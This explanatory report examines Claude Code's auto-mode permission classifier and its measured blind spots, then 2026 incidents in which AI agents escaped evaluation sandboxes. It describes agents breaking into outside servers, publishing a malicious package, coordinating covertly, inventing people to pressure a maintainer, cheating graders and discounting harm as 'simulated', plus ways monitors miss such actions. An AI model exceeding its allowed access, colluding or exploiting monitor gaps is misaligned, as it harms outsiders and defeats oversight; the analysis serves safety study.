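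In auto mode, a classifier, which is a second language model, makes most approval decisions in place of the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several subscription plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code.

### Which actions the classifier checks

Claude Code allows many actions without running the classifier. The agent can read and search files because this changes nothing, and it can edit files in the project folder because users can review the edits through version control. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, changes to files elsewhere on the machine, and requests to connect to addresses outside a sandbox.

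Users can let specific commands skip the classifier, such as the one that runs a project's tests. Auto mode suspends rules that would allow almost anything, such as permission to run any Python code, because they would let the commands that can do the most damage skip the classifier too.

So the database agent could edit a repair script in its project without a check, but the classifier would examine the command that runs the script. The classifier is instructed to judge a command by its real effect. If the agent has just written a script that drops a table, running the script counts as dropping the table.

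The classifier is given the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, because planted instructions usually arrive there. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text. When Anthropic restored the explanations and results, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions. A version given only the agent's actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

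If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell without the results whether the agent looked up the job's owner or guessed.

### A strict filter followed by a slower check

The classifier works in two stages. First, a model quickly screens each action, giving only a yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower check runs only on the few it flags.

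Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% (about 850 of 10,000) | 6.6% | 1.8% (18 of 1,000) |
| Both stages | 0.4% (about 40 of 10,000) | 17% (about 9 of 52) | 5.7% (57 of 1,000) |

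The second stage reviews only the actions that the filter flags, so it can clear an action but can't block one that the filter missed. It cleared about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but it also added misses by clearing about 11% of the overeager actions that the filter had caught.

Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented rate), the second stage would avoid about 800 needless blocks for every additional dangerous action it let through. A company could accept that for ordinary coding but not for work on its only copy of a database.

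The 17% figure is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the agent might force-push, which overwrites the repository's history. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions to fix this, but found no change that was worth its side effects.

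### Why a cheap false alarm allows a stricter guardrail

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the denial as the action's result, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. The session then continues, so Anthropic calls this "deny-and-continue". After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Even a false positive rate of 0.4% would be a serious problem if each false alarm ended the session, because a session with 500 checked actions would have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. With deny-and-continue, the agent usually needs only one more attempt after a false alarm.

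This changes how strict the guardrail should be, because the risk threshold for blocking falls as the penalty for a false alarm falls. Suppose a missed disaster has a penalty of 990. If a false alarm ends the session, with a penalty of 50, the guardrail should block when the risk is above 50 / (50 + 990), or 4.8%. If a false alarm only leads to a retry, with a penalty of 1, it should block above 1 / (1 + 990), or 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but they show why making false alarms less harmful is as useful as making them rarer.

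The quick filter can be far stricter than a guardrail whose decision is final, because its false alarms only trigger a second check by the classifier. If the filter were the only stage, a harmless session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 checked actions on average, compared with about 5,000 with both stages.

Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the total, so an agent can't avoid both limits by taking harmless steps between blocked actions.

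Anthropic has since changed two parts of the March design. Runs without a user present used to stop at the limit, but according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code now skips only the blocked action and keeps working. An overnight job can therefore finish its other work, but a persistent agent can also keep making attempts, some of which the classifier may misjudge.

The other change is that in most sessions the agent no longer receives the reason for a block, only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". This makes it harder for the agent to disguise a blocked action, but it may also reduce the useful work it completes, because the agents that Sankar and colleagues tested did better when they knew which rule they had broken.

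### The August 2026 tests

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human review. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

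Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

These testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding them as a second check would have helped little. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue within the session explains only part of their low refusal rate, because they approved five out of six dangerous commands even early on.

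The study favours auto mode in some ways. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake could not harm anything they cared about. Each tester saw one planted command whose danger was plain from the text, which is the kind a text classifier should recognise best. The study also doesn't measure how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. For people who approve prompts out of habit, these weaknesses are unlikely to reverse the result because the gap is so large. The study is much weaker evidence about a careful engineer reviewing one important change.

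Anthropic's second comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A language model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A score of 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action scored 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

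This is weaker evidence than the tester study, because users chose their own mode. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed an engineer at the technology company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when working on production infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions contain more chances to do serious harm and could look worse even if manual review worked better. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag in each mode.

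Two outside firms attacked auto mode at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the second test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement wasn't limited to known examples.

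Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off. Nearly all of the resistance therefore came from the models, so the test could provide almost no evidence of what auto mode added.

Anthropic ran or commissioned all of this research, and it sells the product.

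### An 81% miss rate on ambiguous tasks

Ji, Li and colleagues (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026) tested auto mode independently in April 2026 and got a very different number. They wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. In each request, the user's aim is clear but its limits are not. In one, the user wants to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", and the cluster also holds similarly named jobs that the agent must leave alone.

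The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many targets they might cover, and how much damage a mistake could do. A fixed rule determined which targets the user had authorised. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the agent, attempted 253 changes, of which 142 were unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 (81%) of the unsafe changes.

| Type of action | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
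| Checked by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| Edits to project files, not checked | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
| All | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The gap between Anthropic's 17% and this 81% is 64 percentage points. Leaving out the unchecked file edits narrows it by only 11 points, so the choice of tasks accounts for most of the difference.

The tasks put authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other, and telling them apart often requires knowing who owns a job or a branch. That information is in the tool results, which the classifier doesn't see. Anthropic had already found that most of the classifier's misses involved consent, and this benchmark tests consent almost exclusively. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because the two measure different kinds of work.

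The classifier seemed to respond more to the size of an action than to whether the user had authorised it. It was more likely to stop a command that deleted several branches than one that deleted a single wrong branch, although differences between the tasks explain part of this pattern. It caught somewhat more unsafe actions where mistakes could do more damage, but the share of safe actions it blocked also rose, from 9.2% to 34.8%.

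The file edits resulted from how Ji and colleagues built their test environment. It used imitation command-line tools, and files in the project folder recorded which jobs and stored objects existed. When the agent couldn't find the tool it expected, it edited those files directly. In the task of deleting stored files, 78 of 84 unsafe actions got through, 49 of them as file edits. The agent edited files because that tool was available, not to evade the classifier.

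This part of the result may overstate the danger for many users, because editing a local list does not normally delete anything from a company's cloud storage. But some projects contain files that control real systems, such as those specifying which servers should exist, and an unchecked edit to one could have serious consequences.

Auto mode made little difference to how many whole tasks the agent finished safely. It finished 42 of the 128 with auto mode and 38 without permission checks. With one run per task, a difference of four could easily be chance. Another language model judged the individual actions, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

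Auto mode has changed since April. Its default rules now block cluster commands that affect more than the resource the user named, and deletions of resources that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. These rules closely match Ji and colleagues' tasks, so the current version might do better on them. According to Anthropic's documentation, edits in the project folder still skip the classifier, except edits to protected files such as the repository's own settings.

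### Harm hidden in the code that a command runs

The classifier can take into account a script that the agent writes, because writing it is one of the agent's actions. But it never receives the contents of a script that was already in the project, even if the agent reads it.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this blind spot. In one task, a user asks the agent to run a database migration with "make migrate". The command looks routine, but the project's existing code also drops three tables. Auto mode allowed the command, which deleted the tables.

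Their alternative, Caper, runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. It saves a snapshot of an isolated container, runs the command there and gives a language model a short report of the effects. If the model allows the command, the container keeps its new state. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason. In the migration task, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and Caper blocked the command. The agent then read the migration script, made a backup and ran only that script, which left the tables intact.

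Wu and colleagues used two benchmarks. SABER has 682 tasks in which the obvious way to fulfil a request does harm. The other benchmark has 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, each paired with a harmless version that uses the same request and command.

| | Harm on SABER | Harm when hidden in a tool | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
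| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Auto mode's classifier ran on an OpenAI model here instead of Anthropic's own, so its rows don't measure the product as Anthropic sells it. The runs without approval also used a different agent program. The last two rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same program, agent and approving model and differ only in how approval works. Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and the hidden-harm benchmark, which may favour their method, but the explanation is convincing. A dangerous task and its harmless version look identical to a classifier that reads only the command, so making the classifier stricter would block more of both.

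Caper can only run commands without network access, because a snapshot can't undo outside effects. A malicious tool might also detect that it is in a test environment and behave well there. Neither benchmark tests for this.

### Hard denials and review by hand

Anthropic's documentation distinguishes soft denials from hard ones, because some actions are too dangerous to depend on a judgement about consent. A soft denial no longer applies if the user asks for exactly that action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. A hard denial applies whatever the user says. By default, hard denials cover sending sensitive data to outsiders, and a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

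Even a hard denial works only if the classifier recognises the action, and in the March tests it missed 5.7% of the artificial data leaks. An administrator can set a firmer boundary with a rule that blocks matching commands before they reach the classifier. Such a rule doesn't rely on a model's judgement, but it can miss a command that is written differently. For instance, a rule for commands that begin with "git push" doesn't match the same command with a folder option inserted after "git". A user can also tell the agent not to push, and the classifier will treat this as a reason to block. This is the least reliable option because the instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation.

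Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, although people in its own study caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If auto mode handles routine actions and a separate rule forces a prompt for a few chosen ones, people can give those few more attention. For the database agent, a company could block deletion of the live database, require approval for any other change to the live server, and leave the rest to the classifier.

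Reducing the number of prompts isn't enough to make reviewers careful, since the testers approved most dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Reviewers also need to know what a command will do. They may approve "Run make migrate?" by reflex, but a warning that the command will drop three tables and that no backup exists gives them a specific reason to refuse.

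## Sandboxes that failed to contain agents in 2026

Security tests depend on sandboxes even more than training does. To measure how well a model can attack computer systems, testers switch off the classifiers that normally block attacks and rely on isolation to protect real targets. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that models in such tests had reached real systems. Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag.

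### What the agents reached

The most extensive incident happened at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the sandbox had no internet access, but the agents got online through previously unknown flaws in its service for installing software packages. They were supposed to work separately, but they left each other messages and divided up the work. Looking for solutions to their tasks, they broke into dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) adds that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

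OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The testing company Irregular had built the exercises. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but they did.

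- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in the hour or so that it was online. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
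- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, all with internet access that AISI had deliberately allowed. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm.

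Two more cases resemble Anthropic's. In an August statement, OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models exploited a real website during one of Irregular's tests. According to Scientific American, a testing error at Meta gave a model internet access, and the model exploited a vulnerability at another company.

Only AISI noticed quickly:

| Test | First known activity outside | Discovery | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
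| OpenAI | 26 May | 19 July | 54 days |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three incidents | April | 24 July | about 3 months |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | about 7 months |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |

OpenAI had earlier warnings. The agents first got online during training, and an OpenAI team saw signs of this in late May. In early July the agents' traffic crashed the package service. Security staff rebuilt it, but the people leading the response didn't know that agents were using it to communicate. By 8 July the agents were online again. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alert.

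Anthropic had stored its transcripts, but no one searched them for months. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed anything either. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff ended all the runs within about an hour of the alert.

### How much misconfiguration explains

Anthropic's explanation changed within six weeks. In July, it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models arguably had good reason to think that everything they found was part of the exercise. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed both an operational security failure and two faults in the models. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. It now describes the two faults as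 recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

The September account is based on experiments. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop. The research model had stopped by itself in the original run but carried on in most reruns, so its stopping may have been luck. Opus 4.7 was easier to influence, and attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

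Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, which is compatible with the newer account. The open connection explains how the models could do harm, but not why Mythos 5 continued after seeing so many signs that the harm was real.

OpenAI names several faults in its models that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, including a habit of cheating that training had reinforced and a tendency to keep trying impossible tasks. An accidentally open connection does not explain the intrusion. No OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Most agents had already found the right flag by cheating, but they kept going because they believed the grader would also check their method. It didn't, so the intrusion did not raise their scores.

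OpenAI also faults its decision to run the test without its usual protections. In an evaluation it built afterwards, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt. OpenAI blames a misconfiguration for the incident involving the website in Irregular's test and says the model mistook the site for part of the simulation. Anthropic gave much the same explanation in July and then revised it.

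AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had to go outside its limits to solve the task. But some agents went outside their limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI also had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, although OpenAI reports that the prompt in the same test named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope.

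Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people have lumped together quite different failures, and that the failures shared a lack of monitoring. The dates above support his point about monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

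### Stricter tests

All three organisations responded by tightening the rules, and Anthropic asked outside testers of its unreleased models to do the same.

| Change | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Pauses | Anthropic stopped its security tests and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and was still holding back its largest planned run in late August. |
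| Internet access | Anthropic's default for security tests is none. AISI now requires a justification for allowing it. |
| Stated limits | Anthropic wants every prompt to list the permitted targets, actions and networks. |
| Checks before a run | Under close supervision, the model first tries to break out of the sandbox. Testers also confirm that the task has a solution. |
| Live monitoring | Anthropic's classifier blocks an attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is false. |

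Anthropic recommends phrasing limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the sandbox, but a claim becomes false, and the model may then infer that whatever it can reach isn't the real internet.

Ending the task is much harsher than auto mode's deny-and-continue, but it makes sense here because a false alarm wastes only one of many test runs, and an agent that has started looking for a way out may well keep looking. OpenAI's 30 minutes are short compared with 54 days, but the Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files took less than two minutes. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut a run down automatically.

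Monitors have weaknesses too. Anthropic tested several on the transcripts of its first three incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three. But a monitor that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it also treated the model's repeated claim to be in a simulation as true. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier. Anthropic says it modified the version used in training to avoid encouraging models to evade it.

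### What a sealed test can't measure

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported milder cases. Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than in the earlier incidents. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since ended live web access in its internal evaluations.

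This protects outsiders, but it also makes the tests less informative. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. Testers can install tools in advance, but only the ones they think of. A model without internet access may therefore look less dangerous than it is, and developers use these results to decide how strong a released model's safeguards must be.

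The stricter rules also make it harder to observe a model's restraint. The research model recognised that its target was real and stopped without prompting, which is the behaviour Anthropic most wants to see. A live monitor would have ended that run long before the model could stop on its own. When a prompt states every limit, the test measures only whether the model obeys stated limits, not whether it would respect unstated ones. Users often leave their limits unstated, as in Ji and colleagues' tests of auto mode.

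Testers can imitate websites and outside systems, but the model may notice. Anthropic simulated parts of the incidents. In one exercise that could not be solved within its limits, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. In a replica of the PyPI incident, however, the two newer models did harm only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right, so the result is weak evidence of how they would treat a real target.

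### Siren

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, November 2026) evaluates whether agents escape their sandboxes during ordinary work. Siren gives Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and places something that would help outside them. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases.

The latest models seldom misused what they found outside the sandbox. Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, reports that they misappropriated credentials or files at rates of 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. Reaching outside the sandbox is therefore a poor guide to misuse, but it still matters because the harm from leaving a real sandbox may depend on what is outside it.

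Anthropic tested three remedies for models reaching outside the sandbox, according to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a report for the Chinese site DoNews. The simplest and most effective was an addition to the system prompt that described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked a permission. Models then reached outside 68% to 96% less often, and the newest did so in about 2% of cases or fewer. The other two remedies were auto mode and a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox. With all three together, misuse fell to 0% in five models and 0.1% in Mythos 5.

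Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios. If each model faced every scenario once, a model that scored zero could still have a true rate of nearly 0.2%. But the scenarios are deliberately tempting, so the rates in ordinary work should be lower.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the models behaved well because they suspected a test. In *When an agent can escape*, claudenews (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that this may explain part of the newer models' restraint. Anthropic's automated audits found that such suspicion influenced a choice or action in 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changes behaviour, or in which direction.

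One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, this made almost no difference (57% and 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment. If suspicion reduced misuse in Siren by the same factor of about five, the latest models' true rates would be roughly 3% to 8%, much higher than the published figures but still far below Mythos 5's.

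In the July incidents, by contrast, the models claimed to be in a simulation and did more harm, apparently because they discounted harm to simulated victims. A model that treats a situation as a test may behave better or worse than in real use, depending on whether it takes the test to be about conduct or skill. A correction that only raises the measured rates, like the one above, could therefore be wrong for some tests.

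### Limiting the damage

In May, before any of these disclosures, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) argued for relying more on containment. It divides risk into the probability of a failure and the damage a failure could do, which it calls the blast radius. Better models and classifiers reduce the probability, but never to zero, while the possible damage grows as agents gain abilities and access. The paper therefore recommends that developers cap the damage by restricting what an agent can reach.

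Anthropic describes a February test in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included, among ordinary setup steps, an instruction to send secret credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, a classifier had nothing suspicious to detect. Limits on the files and addresses the agent could use would have blocked the transfer regardless of the prompt's wording.

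Putting Claude Code in a sandbox also let it work more freely, reducing its permission prompts by 84%. The post concludes more generally that a "tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight."

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, gives reasons to doubt that last step in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). He recounts how OpenAI ignored the signs in May, acted only when a server crashed, and then rebuilt the server without fixing an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. In September, after adding the new controls, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had again reached an outside service. Outside investigators keep finding traces of further agent activity on public websites.

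Much of this evidence comes from badly run sandboxes, which better maintenance would help. But a sandbox only works as well as the people running it, and OpenAI had more reason than most to run one well. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, also passes on a warning about sandboxes themselves. The security firm Trail of Bits tested GPT 5.6-Cyber and concluded that an ordinary virtual machine can't contain an agent with such skills. However, few of the 2026 incidents involved an agent breaking through a sandbox's barriers. Irregular had left its tests open by mistake, while AISI had done so on purpose and saw no agent try to break into AISI's own systems.

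Anthropic reports in its post that an attacker's instructions could get data out of one of its products through an address that the sandbox had to allow for the product to work. It also reports that the virtual machine that isolated Claude hid it from customers' security software, so administrators could only read logs afterwards. Isolation can thus make live monitoring harder, and monitoring was what the July tests most lacked.

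The earlier threshold calculation shows how much is at stake. With a repair worth 10, the guardrail could allow a risk of up to 50% in the sandbox, where a mistake did harm of 10, but only 1% on the live server, where it did harm of 990. Now let q be the chance that the harm from a mistake gets past the sandbox. The expected harm of a mistake becomes

(1 − q) × 10 + q × (harm outside),

and the thresholds fall accordingly. The values of q and the harm to outsiders are invented.

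| Chance q that the sandbox fails | Highest risk to allow if the harm outside is 990 | Highest risk to allow if the harm outside is 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 48% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 34% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 0.1% |

A sandbox that fails once in a hundred times justifies much looser guardrails than the live server's if an escaped agent could reach, at worst, one company's database, but it doesn't justify any loosening if the agent could damage other organisations.

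Green's evidence therefore weakens the case for relaxing oversight and strengthens the case for capping damage. Nobody can measure q well for an agent that may find flaws its developers don't know about, but the harm it could do outside the sandbox is easier to control. Besides keeping credentials out of the sandbox, a developer can separate it from the company's other networks and give the services it depends on only the access they need. OpenAI's package service had its own internet connection, so once the agents could control that service, the sandbox no longer limited where they could go.
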